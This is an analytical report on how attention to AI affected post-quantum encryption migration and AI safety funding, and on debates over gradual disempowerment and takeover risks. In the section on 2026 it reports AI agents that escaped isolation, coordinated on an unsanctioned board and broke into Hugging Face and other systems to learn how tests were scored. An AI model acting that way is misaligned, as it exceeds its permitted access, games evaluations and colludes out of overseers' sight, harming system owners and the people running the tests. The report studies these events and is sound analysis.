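Some people who sell and install security products see AI drawing attention away from other risks. In *AI May Be Dominating Cybersecurity, But Quantum Preparations Can't Wait*, Alspach (2026) quoted Timothy Hollebeek of DigiCert, a certificate authority, for CRN, which covers technology sellers and installers. "Quantum was much more of a popular topic before AI," Hollebeek said, and he thought there was now "a prioritization risk".

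By contrast, Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology, a large reseller, estimated that quantum computing came up in nearly half of his conversations at Black Hat USA, a security conference. He said that customers used to ask whether to prepare for it and were now planning how to do so.

Both can be right, because customers can discuss a subject more than before and still spend less on it than on AI. Alspach thought the hard part was turning recognition into a funded project while AI was taking up so much attention. Neither man gave figures for orders or staff. DigiCert would gain from faster migration, and people who want to talk about quantum computing may seek out a firm that can help. Hollebeek's comment is evidence that a knowledgeable seller has noticed a loss of interest. That is weaker evidence than the FBI officials' account of which agents they moved and why.

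PwC has also begun to use AI as an argument for PQC. Its article *AI is accelerating arrival of Q-Day* (2026) argues that advances in algorithms and error correction, with help from AI, are reducing the resources needed to break today's encryption. ("Q-Day" is the day when someone can break it.) A CISO could use this argument to fund PQC from the AI budget, where money is available.

### Other reasons for slow migration

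PwC asked its security leaders in 2025 to name their three biggest internal obstacles to adopting PQC:

- gaps in the technical expertise needed to adopt the standards (37 percent);
- gaps in knowledge and resources for quantum computing (36 percent);
- problems with existing systems and with connecting data (34 percent);
- priority for nearer-term security work (33 percent);
- poor visibility of where their encryption is weak (29 percent).

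Three other obstacles scored between 24 and 28 percent. Of everything in these surveys, the fourth answer comes closest to measuring displacement directly, and a third of security leaders chose it. That share is large, but no larger than the shares who blamed skills or old systems. The answer also covers every kind of urgent security work, from ransomware to a failed audit, so AI accounts for only part of it.

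Entrust's list, unlike PwC's, included lack of money. The share naming it rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, while lack of in-house expertise rose from 28 to 38 percent. Entrust thought the rise had more to do with other worries fading, so it may not be evidence of displacement. Fewer respondents doubted the security of the new algorithms (32 percent, down from 40) or their own ability to supply the extra computing power (31 percent, down from 38). As in polls about the most important problem, some answers can rise just because others fall.

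Organisations had good reason to wait for PQC standards until August 2024, when these were published. The share of organisations taking part in the work did not grow afterwards, which suggests that missing standards were not the main obstacle. Missing products are a better explanation, since organisations depend on their suppliers to add PQC. But only a third of the organisations in Thales (2025) trusted their telecom or cloud providers to manage the change, so most expected to do some of it themselves.

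The shortage of encryption skills partly predates AI, because few people have ever needed to know which algorithm an old warehouse system uses. Hiring for AI probably takes few cryptographers away, since the two jobs need different training, but it can use up the budget that would have paid their salaries. In KPMG's survey, 74 percent of leaders expected their security teams to grow by more than 11 percent. Whether any of the new staff will work on encryption depends on their managers' priorities.

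Encryption teams have another urgent job that has little to do with AI. Browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed to cut the maximum life of a website's certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029, with the first reduction in March 2026. Organisations will have to renew each certificate more than eight times as often, and those that still do this by hand will need to automate it. That work takes staff from PQC in the short run, but automation should later make it easier to replace every certificate with a post-quantum one.

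Organisations cause some of the delay themselves. Entrust's respondents named the difficulty of finding all their encryption as the biggest obstacle in both years, at 43 percent and then 41 percent. Hollebeek warned that organisations may refuse to start until they have a complete inventory and an ideal plan, and advised starting with the most critical system. Waiting for a complete inventory would slow an organisation even without the surge of attention to AI.

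### How much of the delay is reasonable?

A company whose data loses its value within a year or two can sensibly patch first and leave most of the migration to its suppliers. Many of the organisations that have not begun migrating may be in this position, but the surveys do not separate them from hospitals, law firms and others whose data must stay secret for decades.

In Entrust's survey, three-quarters of respondents expected a quantum computer to break today's public-key encryption within ten years, and 51 percent expected it within five. Only 38 percent said their organisation was preparing, so at least 37 percent expected the break within ten years but worked for an organisation that was not preparing. The respondents are more pessimistic than most quantum specialists, but if they are right, a large organisation that needs twelve years to migrate is already late.

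Those respondents may not control the budget, and some may work for small firms that need to do very little. For the rest, the delay is hard to call a considered choice, because most organisations lack the list of encrypted systems they would need to weigh the migration against other work. Only 43 percent of Entrust's respondents had full visibility of where their organisation uses encryption.

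## Where AI safety money and research have gone

Charities and governments publish many of their AI safety research grants, and researchers publish their papers, whereas companies rarely publish what they spend on replacing old encryption. The grants and papers show roughly which AI safety topics grew, which shrank, and whether money moved before or after the public began to pay attention.

### Shifts by topic

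A dataset from July 2026 covers 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, an important paper or a grant. It includes $763.6 million in grants with a named funder, amount and year.

The largest shift is away from "foundations and strategy", a category that includes philosophical work on humanity's long-term risks, forecasting and mathematical theories of ideal agents. Its share of recorded events fell from 67 percent in 2005–2013 (six of only nine events) to 6 percent in 2024–2026 (about five of 82 events, excluding grants), while technical safety research rose to about 60 percent. By this count, foundations and strategy work stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew.

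The counts are unreliable because the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. Changes at two institutions are better evidence of a decline. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and did much to start the field, closed in April 2024. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the mathematical work began, switched from technical research to communications and policy.

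Grants for AI governance (research and advocacy on laws, institutions and policy) rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. This 46-fold increase starts from an unusually low year and leaves out 2019, when Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gave $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. If that grant is spread evenly at $11 million a year, governance funding grew 2.4-fold between 2020 and 2023, from $12.5 million to $29.4 million, compared with 12-fold without it.

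Evaluations are tests of what AI models can do and whether they behave dangerously. The dataset itemises no funding for them before 2024 and about $96.7 million since then, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. About $76 million of this came from the governments of Canada, Australia and the United States and from the European Union. Much of the money is the entire budgets of new institutes that also do other work, and the Canadian budget covers five years and the Australian one four.

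The dataset also leaves out some earlier money for evaluations. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $325,000 to the evaluations team that later became METR, an independent tester of AI models. The dataset counts the £100 million that the British government announced in April 2023 as field-building, although the institute that grew out of it became one of the main evaluators. Government money for evaluations clearly increased sharply after 2023, but the jump from nothing to $96.7 million exaggerates the increase.

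Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, has the opposite pattern. The dataset records only $1.04 million of grants for it, yet new preprints on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. AI companies probably explain much of the gap, since they employ many of the leading researchers and their own spending never appears in grant records. One rough estimate put the cost of safety teams at four companies at about $32 million a year around 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety. Investors have also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, nearly fifty times the recorded grants for interpretability. The records also leave out non-cash pledges, such as the computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023.

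Coverage is incomplete even for charities. The itemised grants include $177 million from Open Philanthropy, but the fund's own yearly totals add up to about $305 million. A topic's share of grants therefore depends partly on which grants someone could itemise.

### Losing share while gaining dollars

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and supporting new organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

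Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the technical part separately, as $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Subtracting this from the totals leaves security and field-building:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $46 million (27%) | $157 million (45%) | 241% |
| Security and field-building | $122 million (73%) | $194 million (55%) | 59% |
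| Total | $168 million | $351 million | 109% |

Security and field-building's share of funding fell by 18 percentage points, but the amount they received rose by $72 million. A chart of shares alone would make it look as if technical research had displaced them. Whether it did depends on how fast their funding would otherwise have grown. If the earlier trend was 40 percent a year, there was no displacement, and if it was 100 percent, they received about $50 million less than they would have. Two years of figures are not enough to establish the earlier trend. The comparison is also valid only if both documents sort grants in the same way.

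Technical AI safety staff also grew in number while shrinking as a share of the field. An estimate for 2022 put about 300 people in technical AI safety organisations and 100 in non-technical ones, mostly working on policy. The estimate for 2025 was about 600 and 500, which reduced the technical share from 75 to 55 percent. These are counts of people at organisations that someone recognised as part of the field, so they miss many academics and include some people who mostly work on other things.

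Funding growth also overstates how much extra work gets done. The number of technical staff grew by about 21 percent a year, far more slowly than Coefficient Giving's commitments. Part of the difference goes to higher salaries and more computing power, both of which Coefficient encouraged grantees to request. Many commitments cover several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. If the average commitment in 2026 covers two years of work, $1 billion in commitments pays for about $500 million of work a year.

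The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), maintained by the small grant-making platform Manifund, puts AI safety grants from Coefficient, the largest funder, at about $409 million in 2025. This is the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which includes work on other catastrophic risks, so the total is too high for AI safety alone. The lists are the best public record of Coefficient's grants, but they omit a $160 million grant, announced in July 2026, to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

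The bulletin's figures for all funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72 to 54 percent, although its giving more than doubles. The totals count some money twice because funders also give to each other, and several figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation is the second-largest funder on the 2026 list, at $250 million, but it had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

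### Biosecurity's share

Biosecurity, the work of preventing and preparing for dangerous outbreaks, is a good test of whether AI safety takes money from other risks, because the same donors fund both. At Coefficient, biosecurity funding has kept pace with AI safety funding. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million in the first eight months or so of 2026. They made up 15 percent of its combined AI safety and biosecurity grants in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025. If the pace of early 2026 continued, they would total about $217 million for the year, or 18 percent of the combined grants.

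One reason may be that AI now gives funders a reason to support biosecurity. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, a call for applications due in May 2026, warned that AI could make it easier for people to create new biological weapons. When funders see a risk as part of the AI problem, its funding can grow as concern about AI grows, much as the December warning about AI gave security buyers a new reason to replace their encryption.

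The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About 86 percent of that money was for AI and 7 percent for biosecurity, based on what each recipient had recently worked on. All other global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, accounted for about $161,000, or half of one percent.

SFF's earlier rounds seem to have spread money more widely, but nobody has published a breakdown of them in the same detail. Some of the change came from the recipients, because many organisations that the fund had supported for other work moved to AI in the previous year or two. A donor who kept supporting the same groups would have funded more AI work without deciding to. Cuts to a subject are also hard to distinguish from a shortage of applicants, because organisations choose their subjects partly by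 what donors are likely to fund.

### ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days later. AI safety therefore lost one of its largest donors in the same month that its biggest surge of public attention began. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had announced about $160 million in pledges at its launch that year. It had paid $18.7 million to AI safety projects named in records, and another estimate of its AI safety funding is about $32 million. Some recipients had to give money back.

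More surges followed in 2023, including two open letters about the dangers of AI and the summit at Bletchley Park. The table compares them with three yearly measures: Coefficient's giving to technical AI safety, the number of new preprints that use the field's vocabulary (counting each paper once), and safety's share of the papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences. That share is based on an AI model's reading of 55,794 titles and abstracts.

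| Year | Events | Coefficient's technical grants | Preprints | Share of conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | $81.7 million | 351 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | FTX fails, ChatGPT appears (November) | – | 427 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | Open letters, Bletchley summit | $46 million | 890 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | Seoul summit | $46 million | 2,191 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | Safety institutes change their names | $157 million | 3,813 | 6.1% |
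| 2026 | Agent break-ins | – | – | 8.3% (two conferences) |

Researchers responded first. AI safety preprints doubled in 2023, and the number of safety papers at the conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, the largest jump in the series. Most of the papers accepted in 2024 were probably under way in 2023. Some of the rise in preprints may reflect relabelling, as "AI safety" became a more attractive description of work people were already doing.

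Most of the growth in research came from outside the specialised funders and institutes. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a link to one of them, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available. Open Philanthropy appears 120 times in all in the papers' acknowledgements, and no other charitable funder appears more than ten times. Many scientists therefore took up the subject without grants from the charities that specialise in it, though their universities or employers may have paid.

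Governments also responded quickly, and their funding is the clearest case of money following a surge of attention. Britain announced its £100 million less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Government programmes make up about $339 million of the $764 million in itemised grants, or 44 percent, and nearly all of that government money has come since 2023.

The companies were quick to announce money but took much longer to pay it out. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that leading AI developers and charitable partners set up in late 2023. The fund gave out about $4 million in November 2024 and another $5.2 million in December 2025. Manifund reports that the fund now seems to be winding down. Counting this money when it was announced would place it in the 2023 surge, although the fund made its grants over the next two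 years.

Coefficient's technical grants were lower in 2023 and 2024, when public attention was much higher, than in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Large multi-year grants inflate the 2021 figure, including one of $11 million over five years to a research centre at Berkeley, so the real decline was smaller. The 2024 figure is also uncertain, because a count from the public grants database gives only $28 million. On any of these figures, the big increase came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

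The year SFF's funding peaked depends on how its grants are counted. One tally gives yearly totals of $18.1 million in 2022, $42.3 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024, which looks like a response to ChatGPT that quickly faded. The fund's own chart, which Manifund cites, gives $33 million for 2023 and $41 million for 2024, putting the peak a year later.

In a few cases, money came before attention. Governance grants were already rising before ChatGPT, and more than half of their dollar increase between 2018 and 2023 came by the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, about two years before Redwood set out its research programme on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their makers. The grant backed a group of people more than a topic, but Redwood would not have been there to fund if funders had waited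 for AI control to become popular.

### When safety became security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. The new names suggested a move towards cyberattacks and other threats that national security officials recognise, and away from the broader concerns raised at the 2023 summit.

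Some of the British institute's work did move toward security. In April 2026 it found that an Anthropic model had become the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network. But it also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend, which is not security work in the ordinary sense. We can infer little about a budget from a change of name. Staff numbers on each topic before and after the change would be better evidence, but neither government has published them.

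Coefficient more than tripled its technical grants in the year when both governments dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which is also evidence against the idea that money simply tracks political attention.

### The agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) then disclosed four cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real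 systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own.

The Hugging Face case fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. It was sudden, it had an identifiable victim, and it showed that something worse could happen. The later cases fit less well, because by September break-ins during tests were no longer rare and the companies decided when the public heard about them.

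Official inquiries have kept the subject in the news. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, began an investigation that summer and later confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A lawsuit produces hearings and filings for years, so attention may fade more slowly than it does after an oil spill.

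Several funders announced money in the weeks after the break-ins. Manifund lists these:

- Mercor, a company that supplies experts to train AI models, committed $5 million on 15 September. Its list of interests includes agents escaping from test environments.
- SFF offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between AI companies, aimed at risks such as leaks and escapes from test environments.
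- The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years on 14 September. His fund covers a much wider range of subjects, including AI's gradual effects on social behaviour.
- The chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

The Mercor fund and the SFF prize match the incidents most closely. Together they total between $10 million and $25 million, at most 2.5 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. NVIDIA's promise is larger, at about $50 million a year, but it is in computing power, and NVIDIA chose the valuation. The subjects of the Mercor fund and the SFF prize make it likely that the break-ins had some influence on the announcements, but don't prove that they caused them.

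Coefficient Giving's record August is more important and harder to explain. In March 2026 Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not "actually increase dramatically in 2026", because helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time before they can use much money. By September it expected to triple its giving. The break-ins happened between those dates. In its September post, Coefficient mentioned the Hugging Face case when describing the grant to Redwood, whose chief scientist had helped investigate that case.

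But the post attributes the increase to faster progress in AI, a likely wave of new donors, and the time that organisations need to hire and make plans, and does not mention the break-ins as a reason. Coefficient's staff had spent the spring speeding up their grant process, and by about the end of July one tally of funders already listed an expected $1 billion from Coefficient for the year, so it had probably planned most of the increase before the break-ins. Some of the increase could still be a response to them, because Coefficient now approves some grants within two weeks. It committed $10 million to an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety twelve days after the first conversation.

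### Why the money moved

The idea that funders follow attention fits governments best. They had spent little on AI safety before 2023, acted within months of ChatGPT's release, and created institutes around the time of the summits. The idea also fits the companies' joint fund. But ministers may have been responding to AI's capabilities rather than to the attention, since ChatGPT was real evidence of those capabilities as well as a news event.

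Coefficient Giving attributes its growth to what it learned. It explained that by early 2025 better models had made safety experiments more tractable, so money and trained people had become the main limits on progress. Its chief executive also wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted events better than he had. This would explain why technical grants rose in 2025 and not in 2023, though it is the funder's own explanation of its choices. He warned that expecting fast progress because progress has been fast is the sort of reasoning that can drive bubbles.

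The loss of FTX as a donor explains less than it might seem. Its named payments were about 8 percent of the itemised grants of 2022 and 2023. Its unpaid pledges were much larger, and groups that had hired staff in expectation of that money must have suffered, but other donors' totals followed no common pattern afterwards. The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund is a clearer case. The fund made 100 to 200 small grants a year until 2024 and only 20 in 2025, then closed in August 2026, when the field had more money than ever. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work, which is unrelated to public attention. Other programmes have since taken up small grants, including BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had made 1,276 of them by November.

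Donors may also have had more to give. Coefficient's total giving rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, and it planned to expand its work on global health and farm animals too. Its AI safety giving grew by 109 percent, so the larger budget explains only part of that increase. Almost all of SFF's growth in 2026 came from a new donor, Moskovitz. Of the roughly $63 million SFF recommended, $29 million came from him and $34.1 million from Tallinn. Tallinn's share was about as much as the fund had given in total the year before. Moskovitz is also Coefficient's main source of money, so the field's funding is less diverse than a list of funders suggests.

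The date when staff first considered each grant would help most in separating these explanations, because a grant already under review in June 2026 cannot be a response to a break-in in July. Public lists usually give only the award date, and Manifund found that Coefficient's totals for past years still change as staff add or reclassify grants.

Scores for rejected applications would also help show whether funders were following the news or learning. Funders following the news would accept weaker proposals on topics in the headlines, while funders who were learning would hold to the same standard and find that more proposals met it. SFF's 2025 round came in well above its own estimate of $10 million to $20 million, and its 2026 round was more than double the top of the estimated range. The scores would show whether many more applications were good enough, the evaluators had lowered the bar,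 or a second donor had arrived with a budget to spend.

Someone could measure the damage from FTX by comparing groups that held its grants with similar groups that did not. This would require each recipient's yearly income, which American charities have to report, though often a year or more late.

Finer categories would help too. Manifund's Trace database covers more than 4,500 grants, but Manifund warns that an AI model assigned most of the topic labels and that some fund totals are guesses. The conference study has 17 topics but none for gradual AI risks, so work on them could grow or shrink without showing up in either series.

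The biggest gap in the funding data is the AI companies' own spending. If a charity stopped funding interpretability because the companies were hiring every good researcher in the subject, its grants would fall for a sensible reason. But if the companies also moved those researchers to urgent work on test environments after the break-ins, interpretability would lose both the grants and the researchers. Grant records would look the same in both cases, and the companies do not publish how many of their researchers work on each safety topic.

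## Whether the AI safety field neglects slow-moving AI risks

The break-ins of 2026 made one kind of AI danger very visible. Some researchers think AI could do as much harm slowly, as people lose control of their institutions without any single event that makes the news. They also think the AI safety field does too little about this risk.

### How AI could do lasting harm slowly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. This need is easy to overlook because it has never gone away, but AI that did most of the work could remove it:

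- The economy. Pay for human work has made up about 60 percent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies that hand work to AI would undercut those that do not. Wages would shrink, and people's influence as customers would shrink with them.
- The state. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some oil-rich states can afford to ignore theirs. Rulers also have to worry that human police and soldiers will refuse orders, and automated ones would not.
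- Culture. A harmful ideology has always needed living followers, which limited how much damage it could do. AI systems could keep one going without them.

Solving a problem in one area can create one in another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people can still afford food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their labor or taxes.

People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none sought power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while controlling less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford basic needs.

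*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a very powerful AI causes one overwhelming disaster, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms such as manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses weaken a society until a modest shock brings it down for good. For example, years of faked news might destroy trust in banks and officials, so that a bank failure that society would once have survived sets off a general collapse. On this view, people who work on AI's present harms are also working on existential risk. But Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage a society can take, so nobody can use the idea to tell how close a collapse is.

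Power could also end up with a few people. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three ways this could happen. A small group might use AI to seize a government, which would be quick. Owners of AI companies might grow so rich that governments serve them instead of voters. Or most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference.

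In Hadshar's fictional example of the slow version, an AI company wins three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees AI. Within a few years the company's AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members read. The company's executives could take over openly but never need to. Hadshar expects such power to reinforce itself, because the people who hold it can use AI to protect their position. Researchers call a bad arrangement that becomes nearly impossible to change "lock-in".

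### How many people work on these risks

The field already discusses these ideas. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), AI safety researchers most commonly said that AI could cause an existential disaster by taking over with goals nobody intended. Some instead emphasised instability, extreme inequality and gradual disempowerment.

The most detailed count of people is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the source of the estimate of 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. It lists organisations by name, with their main subject and size. Only Formation Research, which has two people, has lock-in as its subject. The group at Charles University in Prague that led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment* has five, and Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies AI's effects on society, has eight. These 15 people are 1.4 percent of the field. Three other groups on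 the list each had a member who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Counting all their staff brings the total to 47, or about 4 percent, though most of the added staff probably work on other things.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and tens on each of many other risks. Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on AI-driven power concentration, and fewer who did so full time. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* attributes most of the effort to Forethought, Formation Research and the author's own group, EuroSafeAI.

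Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on each line of technical research. More than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by correcting its outputs. In total, 10 to 15 people work on two approaches that try to fit AI to human institutions and practices.

| Work | People | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
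| AI alignment and control | about 1,000 | 80,000 Hours |
| Iterative alignment | over 500 | Arb Research |
| Organisations that mainly test AI models (three) | 100 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Organisations that mainly work on AI security (five) | 21 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Power concentration caused by AI | a few dozen | Hadshar |
| Gradual disempowerment and lock-in (three organisations) | 15 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |

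None of these is a good count. The organisation list is based on team pages, LinkedIn and guesswork. One reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Iterative alignment is also ordinary product work at AI companies, so not all of its 500 people are trying to prevent a takeover. Arb Research leaves out misuse, policy, strategy and indirect risks, which excludes most work on slow harms and on AI-assisted cyberattacks.

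People who study slow harms are probably the easiest to miss. A political scientist who studies how oil revenue affects democracy works on part of Kulveit's problem but wouldn't appear on any list of AI safety staff. Hadshar notes that many people in governments, courts, universities and campaign groups work on concentrated power in general. Even more people are missed in cybersecurity, because security companies and the security teams of other firms employ far more than the 21 people in the table.

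Grants and papers are even harder to count, because the public databases and the study of conference papers have no category for gradual AI risks. Lack of money may not be the main limit on this work. In a reply to *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's announcement of the profile, a Coefficient Giving staff member rated the risk as at least equal to AI takeover. They hoped that ten times as many people would be working on it by 2027 and offered to fund people who wanted to move into the area. A small grant total could mean that few people had applied.

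### What field leaders said in February 2026

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey on whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into particular problems. They rated each problem from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), and 59 agreed to share their answers.

The strongest result was for AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals nobody intended, scored −0.14. Opinion on this depended on when people expected AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who thought such AI would probably arrive by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned substantially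 towards less.

If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error for 59 people would be about 0.13. The score of −0.14 would then be only about one standard error below zero, so it could easily be due to chance. The preference for more work on human takeover would be about six standard errors above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

Bias is a better objection to the poll. A critic on the forum where the organisers published the results argued that they had invited people who largely shared a set of ideas, given them a reading list that promoted work on human takeover, and then polled them. The critic guessed that the group represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Another critic said that some groups were missing or under-represented, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers.

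An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. The organiser did not have full data on this, and accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic did. With the date of each answer, the organisers could compare early answers with late ones.

The survey question was also ambiguous. Respondents who imagined a fixed budget had to mark something down to raise anything else, while those who imagined a growing budget could mark everything up. The term "human takeover" also covers both a weekend coup and a slow loss of democracy. The survey is evidence that many leaders thought the field had concentrated too much on misaligned AI, but it does not show that they wanted more work on slow risks.

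### The case for putting sudden risks first

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives the most detailed argument against moving many people to work on gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that ordinary people could lose most of their power, but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if AI systems do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money would still decide which films, books and ideas succeed, even if AI produced them all.

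Davidson also asks how heads of state and the chiefs of AI companies would lose control if their AI were aligned. He argues that they could ask a truthful AI where their choices were leading, and that only a few dozen of them would have to agree to change course. He thinks all humans could lose power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

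He adds that the most distinctive scenarios rely on moderately misaligned AI, which might not last long. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would work on alignment for years while people gradually lost influence. The systems would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, and sabotage would make this an ordinary case of AI seeking power.

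Davidson concludes that the AI safety field should leave most work on gradual risks until later. He argues that by the time anyone can see an AI takeover or a coup coming, it may be too late to stop it, and powerful opponents will be resisting. A gradual problem would leave people time to understand it, and they could use much better AI to solve it. If everyone were losing power, everyone would also have a strong reason to act.

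Recent forecasts strengthen the case for urgency. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If they are right, only the people working now can do much about a takeover by the first such systems. The leaders' answers split by expected date, so a survey taken after these forecasts might well have shown more support for work on misaligned takeover.

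A sudden catastrophe would also make work on slower risks pointless, but this possibility reduces the work's value only by the chance that the catastrophe happens first. In the February survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Even if all of that risk were sudden, work on gradual risks would keep 75 percent of its value. Nine of the 59 respondents put the chance at 70 percent or more, and by their estimates this work might keep only 30 percent or less.

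It is also unclear what more people would do. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* recommends research to understand the problem, because it is unclear which remedies would work. Hadshar thinks that power concentration deserves much more effort, but that badly executed plans could backfire. She also thinks that most people should keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. A small group of researchers may be about right while the remedies are this uncertain.

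### Whether people could respond in time

Davidson's advice to wait depends on people seeing the problem and still being able to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to see it and might also be unable to fix it. The economy might grow quickly while people lost influence over it, so the usual statistics would look excellent. The first companies and politicians to rely on AI would do well, encouraging others to copy them. By the time the harm was obvious, governments might no longer need taxes from workers, and automated policing might prevent protests.

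Hadshar thinks losing the ability to understand events might be especially important, because people who lose it will probably lose on everything else too. She found surprisingly little analysis of how this might happen. There is little evidence on how quickly such abilities fade, and Sahoo's model of shrinking human capacity assumes the decline.

The timing can be written in the same way as Mosca's rule for encryption. Let s be the year in which clear signs of harm appear, y the number of years a remedy takes, and r the year after which people can no longer correct the problem. Waiting for clear signs is safe only if

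s + y < r

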